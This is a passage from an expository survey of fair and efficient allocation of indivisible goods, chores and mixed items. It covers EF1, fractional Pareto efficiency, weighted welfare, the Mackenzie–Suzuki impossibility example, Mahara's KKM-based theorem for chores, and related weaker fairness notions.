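|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 |
| Bob | 3 | 1 |

Suppose Alice has good a and Bob has good b, giving them utilities of 3 and 1. This allocation is Pareto efficient, because exchanging the goods would hurt Alice, and giving both to one agent would hurt the other. But if Alice took b and a third of a, her utility would still be 3, while Bob's would rise to 2. The original allocation is therefore not fPO.

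No weights select it either. With additive values, a weighted sum is largest when each item goes to an agent with the highest weighted value for it. Alice can get a only if her weight is at least as high as Bob's, but Bob can get b only if his weight is at least twice hers.

One direction of the general equivalence is easy to prove. If an allocation maximises a sum with positive weights, no lottery can have a higher expected sum, because its expected sum is an average of sums that are no higher. A Pareto improvement by lottery would raise the expected sum, so none exists. For the other direction, Mackenzie and Suzuki use Farkas' lemma, a result about systems of linear inequalities. It implies that either some lottery is a Pareto improvement or the allocation maximises a sum with positive weights.

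The four-chore example shows how the weights can adapt to the instance. Alice has a cost of 1 for every chore, and Bob has a cost of 1 for a and 4 for each of the others. In the efficient EF1 allocations, Bob does a and one other chore. Weights of 4 for Alice and 1 for Bob support these allocations, because Alice and Bob then have equal weighted costs for b, c and d, and Bob has the lower weighted cost for a. If Alice and Bob swap costs, their weights must swap too.

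With these weights, the objective has the same value whoever does b, c and d, so the rule could choose the fair allocation or give Bob all four chores. A method based on weights therefore has to find suitable weights and then choose among the tied allocations.

Market methods do this through prices. The first-order conditions for the equal-income market imply that its division of goods maximises a weighted sum of utilities, where each agent's weight is 1 divided by her utility at that division. For indivisible items that are all goods or all chores, an allocation that is both EF1 and fPO always exists, so suitable weights always exist.

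### Mixed items for which no weights work

In July 2026, Mackenzie and Suzuki showed that this is not true for mixed manna, even with three agents, four items and additive values. Their example is a slightly changed version of this instance, with a good *g*, two small chores *c₁* and *c₂*, and a large chore *C*:

| | *g* | *c₁* | *c₂* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Bob | 5 | −2 | −2 | −5 |
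| Carol | 5 | −2 | −2 | −5 |

**EF1 requires one agent to have both *g* and *C*.** Suppose different agents have them. The agent with *C* envies the agent with *g*, and her envy is smallest when she has only *C* and the agent with *g* also has both small chores. If Alice has *C*, she then values her own bundle at −4 and the other at 1, and removing one item reduces this difference of 5 by at most 4. If Bob or Carol has *C*, the difference is at least 6 and removing one item reduces it by at most 5, so some envy remains in every case.

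**Neither of the other two agents can have both small chores.** If one did, the third would have nothing, and the agent with both chores would still envy the third after disregarding one chore.

Now suppose that positive weights *α*, *β* and *γ* for Alice, Bob and Carol select an allocation that meets both conditions. There are three possibilities for who has *g* and *C*:

- **Alice has them.** Comparing her with Bob, her weighted value for *g* must be at least as high as his, so 3*α* ≥ 5*β*. Her weighted cost for *C* must be no higher than his, so 4*α* ≤ 5*β*. Together these give 4*α* ≤ 3*α*, which is impossible.
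- **Bob has them.** Comparing him with Carol gives *β* ≥ *γ* for the good and *β* ≤ *γ* for the chore, so their weights are equal. Comparing Bob with Alice for *g* gives 5*β* ≥ 3*α*. Since Alice cannot have both small chores, Bob or Carol has at least one, which requires 2*β* ≤ *α*. Hence 5*β* ≥ 3*α* ≥ 6*β*, which is impossible.
- **Carol has them.** The argument is the same with Bob's and Carol's names exchanged.

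So no choice of weights selects an EF1 allocation, however the rule breaks ties. Every fPO allocation maximises some positively weighted sum, so no allocation is both EF1 and fPO.

### Why a fair and efficient allocation still exists

If Bob gets all four items, the allocation is EF1 and Pareto efficient. Bob values his bundle at −4, but at 1 without *C*, so disregarding that chore ends his envy of the others, who have nothing. Alice values the four items together at −3 and Carol at −4, so neither envies him.

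The allocation is Pareto efficient because moving some of Bob's items cannot help anyone without hurting someone else. Everything except *g* is a chore, so anyone who receives an item must also receive *g* to avoid being worse off. This means only one person can receive items. Bob would lose by giving away *g* alone or with only small chores, because he values each of those sets positively. He would give away *g* with *C* and at least one small chore, but Alice and Carol both value every such set negatively. The only remaining set is *g* and *C*, which Bob and Carol value at zero and Alice at −1, so moving it helps nobody.

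Splitting *g* makes an improvement possible. If Alice takes both small chores and two thirds of *g*, her utility stays at zero, while Bob's rises from −4 to −10/3. If items can't be split, Alice would need all of *g* to accept the small chores, which would leave Bob with only *C* and make him worse off.

In this instance, Pareto efficiency depends on a tie. If Carol valued *g* and *C* together slightly above zero, moving them to her would help her without hurting Bob. Mackenzie and Suzuki therefore change the values slightly so that Bob strictly prefers keeping the pair. Changing his value for *C* from −5 to −4.9 does this. All the conclusions still hold, and they now survive any sufficiently small further change to the values, so the conflict between EF1 and fPO does not depend on exact ties.

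The example rules out proofs and algorithms that always produce an fPO allocation, including those that maximise a weighted sum or keep every item with an agent who would choose it at market prices. It does not rule out methods that look only for ordinary Pareto efficiency.

Mackenzie and Suzuki found the same gap for goods when values are not additive. In their example, goods a and b are worth 1 each and c and d are worth 3 each. Alice can use only one of a and c and only one of b and d, while Bob can use only one of a and d and only one of b and c. The EF1 allocations give utilities of (3, 4) or (4, 3), and all of them are Pareto efficient. But if one agent gets a and b and the other gets c and d, the utilities are (2, 6) or (6, 2). Tossing a coin between these two allocations gives each agent an expected utility of 4, so no EF1 allocation is fPO.

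Mackenzie and Suzuki proved that an EF1 and Pareto-efficient allocation always exists for this class of values, in which agents agree on what each good is worth but differ in which combinations they can use. Their weight-free proof starts from a leximin choice of usable goods and then hands out the leftover goods in an order that preserves EF1.

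## Do fair and efficient allocations of chores and mixed items exist anyway?

Despite the impossibility theorem, an EF1 and Pareto-efficient allocation always exists for chores, and for mixed items when there are two agents. Nobody knows whether this holds for mixed items with three or more agents. The proofs use picking orders, market prices and a fixed-point theorem instead of a welfare function.

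### EF1 alone for mixed items

In the earlier example, two agents value four items at 2, −3, −3 and −3, and plain round-robin leaves them with −1 and −6. When all items are goods, a later picker's disadvantage comes only from the first good the other agent takes, and when all are chores, an agent's disadvantage comes only from the last chore she takes. The second picker in the example has both disadvantages, but EF1 lets him disregard only one item.

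Aziz and colleagues designed double round-robin so that no agent suffers both disadvantages with respect to the same person:

1. Set aside the items that nobody values positively, and add dummy chores worth zero until their number is a multiple of *n*. The agents pick from these in the order 1, 2, …, *n*, repeated until none are left.
2. The agents pick from the remaining items in the reverse order, *n*, …, 2, 1. An agent who sees nothing she likes passes.

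In the example, adding one dummy chore brings the number of chores to four. Alice picks the dummy, and after three more picks she has one real chore and Bob has two. Bob then picks first from the remaining items and takes the good. The totals are −3 for Alice and −4 for Bob, and Bob's envy disappears if he ignores one chore.

To see why this always works, suppose Alice comes before Bob in the first phase. She picks a chore before he does in every round, so she does not envy his chores. She may envy his items from the second phase, but removing the first one he took eliminates that envy. Bob picks first in the second phase, so he does not envy Alice's items from that phase. He may envy her chores, but removing the last chore he picked eliminates that envy. Since values are additive, removing the same single item in each case also eliminates any envy of the other's whole bundle.

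*Almost Envy-Freeness for Additive Mixed Manna with Entitlements* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) and *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (Teh, 2026), both from September 2026, show that EF1 allocations of mixed items also exist when agents have unequal entitlements and compare bundles per unit of entitlement. Both methods first combine some goods with chores that the goods outweigh, then let agents pick the resulting bundles, because running two weighted picking orders one after the other is not enough to guarantee EF1.

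Like plain round-robin, these procedures can produce inefficient allocations. Making Pareto improvements to an EF1 allocation until none are left would make it efficient, but an improvement can break EF1, and finding one is NP-hard.

### Two agents

For two agents, Aziz and colleagues found a method that guarantees both properties. It adapts Adjusted Winner, a procedure by Brams and Taylor for divisible goods. Any item that one agent likes and the other does not goes to the one who likes it. The method then calls one agent the winner and the other the loser, and divides the other items as follows:

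1. Give the winner all the goods and the loser all the chores.
2. Rank the items by the size of the loser's value divided by the size of the winner's value, ignoring minus signs, with the highest ratio first.
3. Go down the ranking, moving each good to the loser and each chore to the winner. Stop as soon as the allocation is EF1 from the loser's point of view.

In their example, Alice is the winner and Bob is the loser:

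| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Bob | 4 | −3 | 6 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Ratio | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Alice starts with a, c and d, and Bob with the four chores.

| Last item moved | Bob's value for his bundle | Bob's value for Alice's bundle | EF1 for Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −9 | 12 | No |
| a, to Bob | −5 | 8 | No |
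| b, to Alice | −2 | 5 | No |
| c, to Bob | 4 | −1 | Yes |

After the second move, Bob would still envy Alice even without c, since the rest of her bundle is worth −1 to him and his own is worth −2. Moving c to Bob ends his envy. Alice keeps b and d, which are worth 0 to her, and she doesn't envy Bob because she values his bundle at −9.

The allocation is Pareto efficient at every stage because it maximises a weighted sum of utilities. At the end of the example, the weights can be 2.5 for Alice and 1 for Bob. Bob then has the higher weighted utility for a, c, e, f and g, and Alice has the higher weighted utility for b and d. The allocation is therefore even fractionally Pareto efficient.

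The procedure must stop, because if every item moved, the loser would have all the goods and the winner all the chores. When it stops, the allocation is also EF1 for the winner. To see why, let *X* be the winner's bundle and *Y* the loser's, both without the last item moved. Before that move, the allocation was not EF1 for the loser, so she preferred *X* to *Y*. If the allocation were not EF1 for the winner after the move, the winner would prefer *Y* to *X*. Both would then have gained by exchanging *X* and *Y* before the move, with the last item staying where it was, which is impossible because that allocation was Pareto efficient.

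Pareto efficiency does not mean that the total utility is large. Teh proved that for two agents and mixed items, requiring EF1 can reduce the largest possible total by any factor, even if both agents have the same value for all the items together. For two agents and chores alone, the total cost never has to rise by more than a quarter. The following values show the problem with mixed items:

| | Each of 97 goods | Each of 96 chores | One other good |
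|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Total utility is largest, at 100, when Alice gets the 97 goods and Bob gets everything else. Alice's utility is then 194 and Bob's is −94. No EF1 allocation has a total above 5, because EF1 requires Bob's utility to be at least 1. Moving 95 of Bob's chores to Alice gives an EF1 allocation with a total of 5, where Alice's utility is 4 and Bob's is 1. This allocation is Pareto efficient, because Alice would need a good from Bob in return for taking his last chore, and any good that made up for the chore would be worth at least as much to Bob as getting rid of it.

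### Using prices to find fair allocations of goods

With more than two agents, the main difficulty is to find weights that work for every pair at once. Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish developed a way to do this for goods in 2018, using prices. Suppose each agent *i* has a positive weight *wᵢ*, and each good goes to an agent with the highest weighted value for it. Let that weighted value be the good's price, and write *p(S)* for the total price of a set *S*. If *p(Aᵢ)* is at least the price of *j*'s bundle without some good *g*, then

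*wᵢuᵢ(Aᵢ) = p(Aᵢ) ≥ p(Aⱼ without g) ≥ wᵢuᵢ(Aⱼ without g)*.

The last step holds because no agent's weighted value for a good exceeds its price. Dividing by *wᵢ* gives EF1. We can therefore compare the bundles' prices instead of checking how every agent values every bundle. An allocation that passes this test for every pair is *price envy-free up to one item*.

The 2018 algorithm moves goods and raises prices until the allocation passes its test. According to Mahara, a measure of progress rises throughout, so the algorithm must end, and it gives an EF1 and Pareto-efficient allocation. A further limit argument shows that an EF1 and fPO allocation exists, but it doesn't provide an algorithm for finding one.

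### Why chores took longer

The same test works for chores if we replace prices with wages. Each chore goes to an agent with the lowest weighted cost for it, and that weighted cost is the chore's wage. If *i*'s total wage without one of her chores is at most *j*'s total wage, the same reasoning gives EF1.

In the four-chore example, Alice's costs are all 1 and Bob's are 1, 4, 4 and 4. With the earlier weights of 4 for Alice and 1 for Bob, the wage is 1 for a and 4 for each of the others. If Bob does a and b and Alice does the other two, he earns 5 and she earns 8. Without one of her chores, she would earn 4, which is less than Bob earns, so the allocation passes. If Bob did all four chores, he would earn 13 and Alice nothing, so that allocation would fail, although it also has the lowest weighted cost.

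But the proof that the algorithm stops does not work for chores. Mahara explains that changes in wages and transfers of chores can push the measure of progress in opposite directions. For years, researchers could prove only special cases, including those where each chore has one of two possible costs and those with only two types of chores. Garg, Murhekar and Qin (2022), in *New Algorithms for the Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores*, found fast algorithms for three agents, and for any number of agents with at most two different cost functions between them. The case of four agents remained open until 2025.

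### Mahara's theorem

In a proof published in 2026, Mahara finds suitable weights without following a sequence of price changes. Two agents are enough to show the idea. We first change Bob's costs in the four-chore example slightly, to 1, 3.9, 4 and 4.1. Let Bob's weight be 1 and Alice's be *w*. When *w* is small, Alice does all the chores and Bob earns less than she does, and when *w* is large, the reverse is true. So at some *w* in between, either agent can be the one who earns no more than the other, depending on how we break ties.

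Here *w* = 4 is such a weight. Bob must do a and b, which pay 1 and 3.9, and Alice must do d, which pays 4. Chore c also pays 4, and either of them can do it:

| Who does c | Alice's wage | Bob's wage | Passes the wage test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 8 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Bob | 4 | 8.9 | No |

With two agents, the shared chore goes to the one who earns less without it. If that chore is removed, she again earns no more than the other agent. He does not earn too much either, because *w* is chosen so that he can be the lower earner when she has the shared chore. In the original example, this gives the EF1 allocation with costs of 2 and 5.

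For any number of agents, the proof has the following steps:

1. **Perturb the costs.** A tiny change to the costs removes coincidences between their ratios. If the change is small enough, an allocation that is EF1 and fPO for the new costs is EF1 and Pareto efficient for the original ones.

2. **Mark a region for each agent.** Consider all lists of non-negative weights that add up to 1. Agent *i*'s region contains the lists for which some allocation with the lowest weighted cost gives her a wage no higher than anyone else's. In calculating these costs, Mahara shifts all the weights slightly so that none is exactly zero.

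3. **Find a common point.** The Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz (KKM) lemma, a relative of fixed-point theorems, states that closed regions of this kind share a point if every list lies in the region of some agent whose weight is positive. This condition holds here. If all the weights are positive, the lowest earner qualifies. If somebody's weight is zero, she has a lower weighted cost for every chore than an agent whose weight is at least 1/*n*. That agent therefore gets no chores and earns nothing, so she qualifies.

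4. **Combine the allocations.** At the common point, each agent has an allocation that suits her, but these may be different allocations. We can draw a network that links each agent to the chores she could do at the lowest weighted cost. Because of the perturbation, the network has no cycles, and it follows that at most *n* − 1 chores have more than one possible owner. Let *r* be the highest wage that any agent earns from the chores that only she can do. Mahara first finds an allocation in which everyone earns at least *r*. A discrete procedure then passes shared chores along paths in the network until nobody would earn more than *r* without her best-paid chore. The allocation now passes the wage test for every pair.

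The perturbation matters for step 4. Mahara gives an example of a network with three agents, four chores and a cycle. For each agent there is a suitable allocation, but no single allocation passes the test.

The steps above prove ordinary Pareto efficiency for the original costs. Mahara proves the result for fPO separately and extends both results to agents with unequal entitlements. The stricter standard EFX cannot replace EF1. According to *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Constant-Factor EFX Allocations of Chores* (2026), He and Tao showed that some instances with additive costs have no EFX allocation.

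The KKM lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist but gives no fast way to find them. Mahara gives an algorithm that finds an EF1 and Pareto-efficient allocation in polynomial time for any fixed number of agents. This result does not give a polynomial-time algorithm when the number of agents can grow, as *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Constant-Factor EFX Allocations of Chores* noted in November 2026.

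### Weaker guarantees for mixed items

Mahara's theorem has no exact counterpart for mixed items, because Mackenzie and Suzuki showed that EF1 and fPO can conflict. Several weaker forms of fairness are always compatible with efficiency. To compare them, we can return to the instance from the previous section:

| | *g* | *c₁* | *c₂* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Bob | 5 | −2 | −2 | −5 |
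| Carol | 5 | −2 | −2 | −5 |

Suppose that Alice does both small chores, Bob gets *g* and *C*, and Carol gets nothing. Weights of 3 for Alice and 2 for each of the others show that the allocation is fPO. It is not EF1, because Alice's bundle is still worth −1 to her without one chore, while Carol's is worth 0. Bob and Carol envy nobody. The allocation satisfies all five of the following conditions:

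| Condition | What it requires for each agent | Why Alice's bundle qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| PROP1 | Gaining one good or dropping one chore gives her an equal share | Without *c₁* she has −1, which is an equal share |
| Envy-free up to *n* − 1 reallocations (EFR-(*n* − 1)) | Reassigning items from a set of at most *n* − 1, the same set for everyone, ends all her envy | If Carol takes *c₁*, Alice values every bundle at −1 |
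| Introspectively envy-free up to one item (IEF1) | Adding one item to her own bundle, or dropping one, ends all her envy | With *g* she would have 1, and no other bundle is worth more than 0 |
| Extrospectively envy-free up to one item (XEF1) | Removing a good from an envied bundle, or adding a chore to it, ends her envy of that agent | Adding *C* to Carol's bundle, or removing *g* from Bob's, makes it worth −4 |
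| Envy-free up to one transfer (EF1T) | Moving one good from the envied bundle to hers, or one of her chores the other way, ends her envy of that agent | Moving *c₁* to Carol makes both bundles worth −1, and moving it to Bob makes his worth −2 |

EF1 implies PROP1, IEF1, XEF1 and EF1T. The earlier proof that EF1 implies PROP1 also shows that EF1 implies IEF1, which implies PROP1.

Aziz, Moulin and Sandomirskiy proved in 2020 that a PROP1 and fPO allocation of mixed items always exists, and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one. PROP1 can be far from EF1, because the good that an agent imagines gaining may belong to someone other than the person she envies. Suppose that three agents all value one large good at 10, each of eleven small goods at 1, and a chore at −1. Carol gets the large good, Bob gets the small goods and the chore, and Alice gets nothing. Since the agents agree on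 all the values, every allocation is fPO. This one is also PROP1, because Carol and Bob each have more than an equal share of 20/3, and Alice would too if she gained the large good. But we would have to remove ten goods from Bob's bundle to end her envy of him.

**Reallocations.** Barman and colleagues proved in 2025 that an EFR-(*n* − 1) and Pareto-efficient allocation always exists. The reassignments that make each agent envy-free also produce Pareto-efficient allocations. For a fixed number of agents, they can find the initial allocation and these reassignments in polynomial time. The example with the large good satisfies the condition, because giving that good to Alice would leave her with no envy.

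The number *n* − 1 is the smallest possible, even without the efficiency requirement. Suppose there are *n* − 1 identical chores. However we divide them, at least one agent has none. Any agent with a chore envies that agent unless all her own chores are removed, so the common set must contain every chore.

In *Fair and efficient allocation of indivisible items under category constraints*, Igarashi and Meunier (2025) independently studied problems in which items belong to categories and each agent may receive only a limited number of items from each category. They also used the KKM lemma, and Barman and Verma credit them with its first use for indivisible items. With *k* categories, up to min(*k* + 1, *n*) · (*n* − 1) items may need to move, which is at most *n*(*n* − 1). The bound from Barman and colleagues is lower but applies only without such constraints.

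**Changes to one bundle.** Barman and Verma proved that an IEF1 and fPO allocation of mixed items always exists. For chores, IEF1 is the same as EF1, so their theorem includes Mahara's result for equal entitlements. Any allocation that is IEF1 and Pareto-efficient also satisfies EFR-(*n* − 1). At least one agent envies nobody, because otherwise the agents in a cycle of envy could all gain by passing their bundles around it. The other agents need one item each, and these items form the common set.

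But the allocation in the example with the large good, where Alice gets nothing, also satisfies IEF1. She could add Carol's good to her own bundle, which would then be worth 10, as much as Bob's or Carol's.

Barman and Verma proved the corresponding theorem for XEF1. XEF1 is the same as EF1 for goods, so it rules out such allocations of goods, but it can be very weak for chores. Suppose that three agents all value one large chore at −10 and each of ten small chores at −1. Bob does the small chores, Carol does the large one, and Alice does nothing. Bob's envy of Alice disappears if we add the large chore to her bundle, so the allocation is XEF1. Under EF1, he could disregard only one small chore, which would leave him with nine.

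The proofs of both theorems extend the KKM approach, but mixed items create a new difficulty. If Alice values every item at 1 and Bob values every item at 0, any positive weights give Alice everything. Bob then always has the lower total price, so no weights satisfy the condition the IEF1 proof requires for him. Barman and Verma add an imaginary good that everyone values equally, which Bob can receive for suitable weights. The good is small enough that removing it later doesn't affect the conclusion. Their method for combining the allocations needs at most *n* rounds, compared with roughly *n*³ in Mahara's proof.

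Lin and colleagues proved in September 2026 that an EF1T and fPO allocation always exists. For agents with equal entitlements, EF1T allows one agent to envy another by up to twice the size of a single item from their two bundles, whereas EF1 allows only its size. For example, when two agents divide ten identical goods, a split of four and six satisfies EF1T but not EF1. Neither example with a large item satisfies EF1T, because transferring one small good or chore would leave most of the envy. Lin and colleagues also showed that if the hypothetical transfer counts for less than the item's full value in either bundle, some instances have no allocation that meets the condition and is fPO, so their result is the best possible of its kind.

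### Does EF1 always coexist with efficiency for mixed items?

Nobody has proved that every instance with additive values has an allocation that is both EF1 and Pareto efficient, or found a counterexample. Teh listed the question as open in September 2026. Such allocations do exist when there are two agents (by the two-agent method), when all agents have identical values, and in some cases where each agent uses only three different values.

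The example from Mackenzie and Suzuki has an EF1 and Pareto-efficient allocation, so it does not answer the question. But it rules out a proof like Mahara's, which relies on fPO.

Barman and Verma point out that the known methods for reaching Pareto efficiency without fPO rely on maximising welfare, such as the product of values for goods. The impossibility theorem rules out that approach for chores too. Ordinary Pareto efficiency is also harder to work with directly, because checking it is co-NP-hard even for additive values, where fPO can be checked quickly. A method that checks Pareto efficiency quickly in every case is therefore unlikely to exist.
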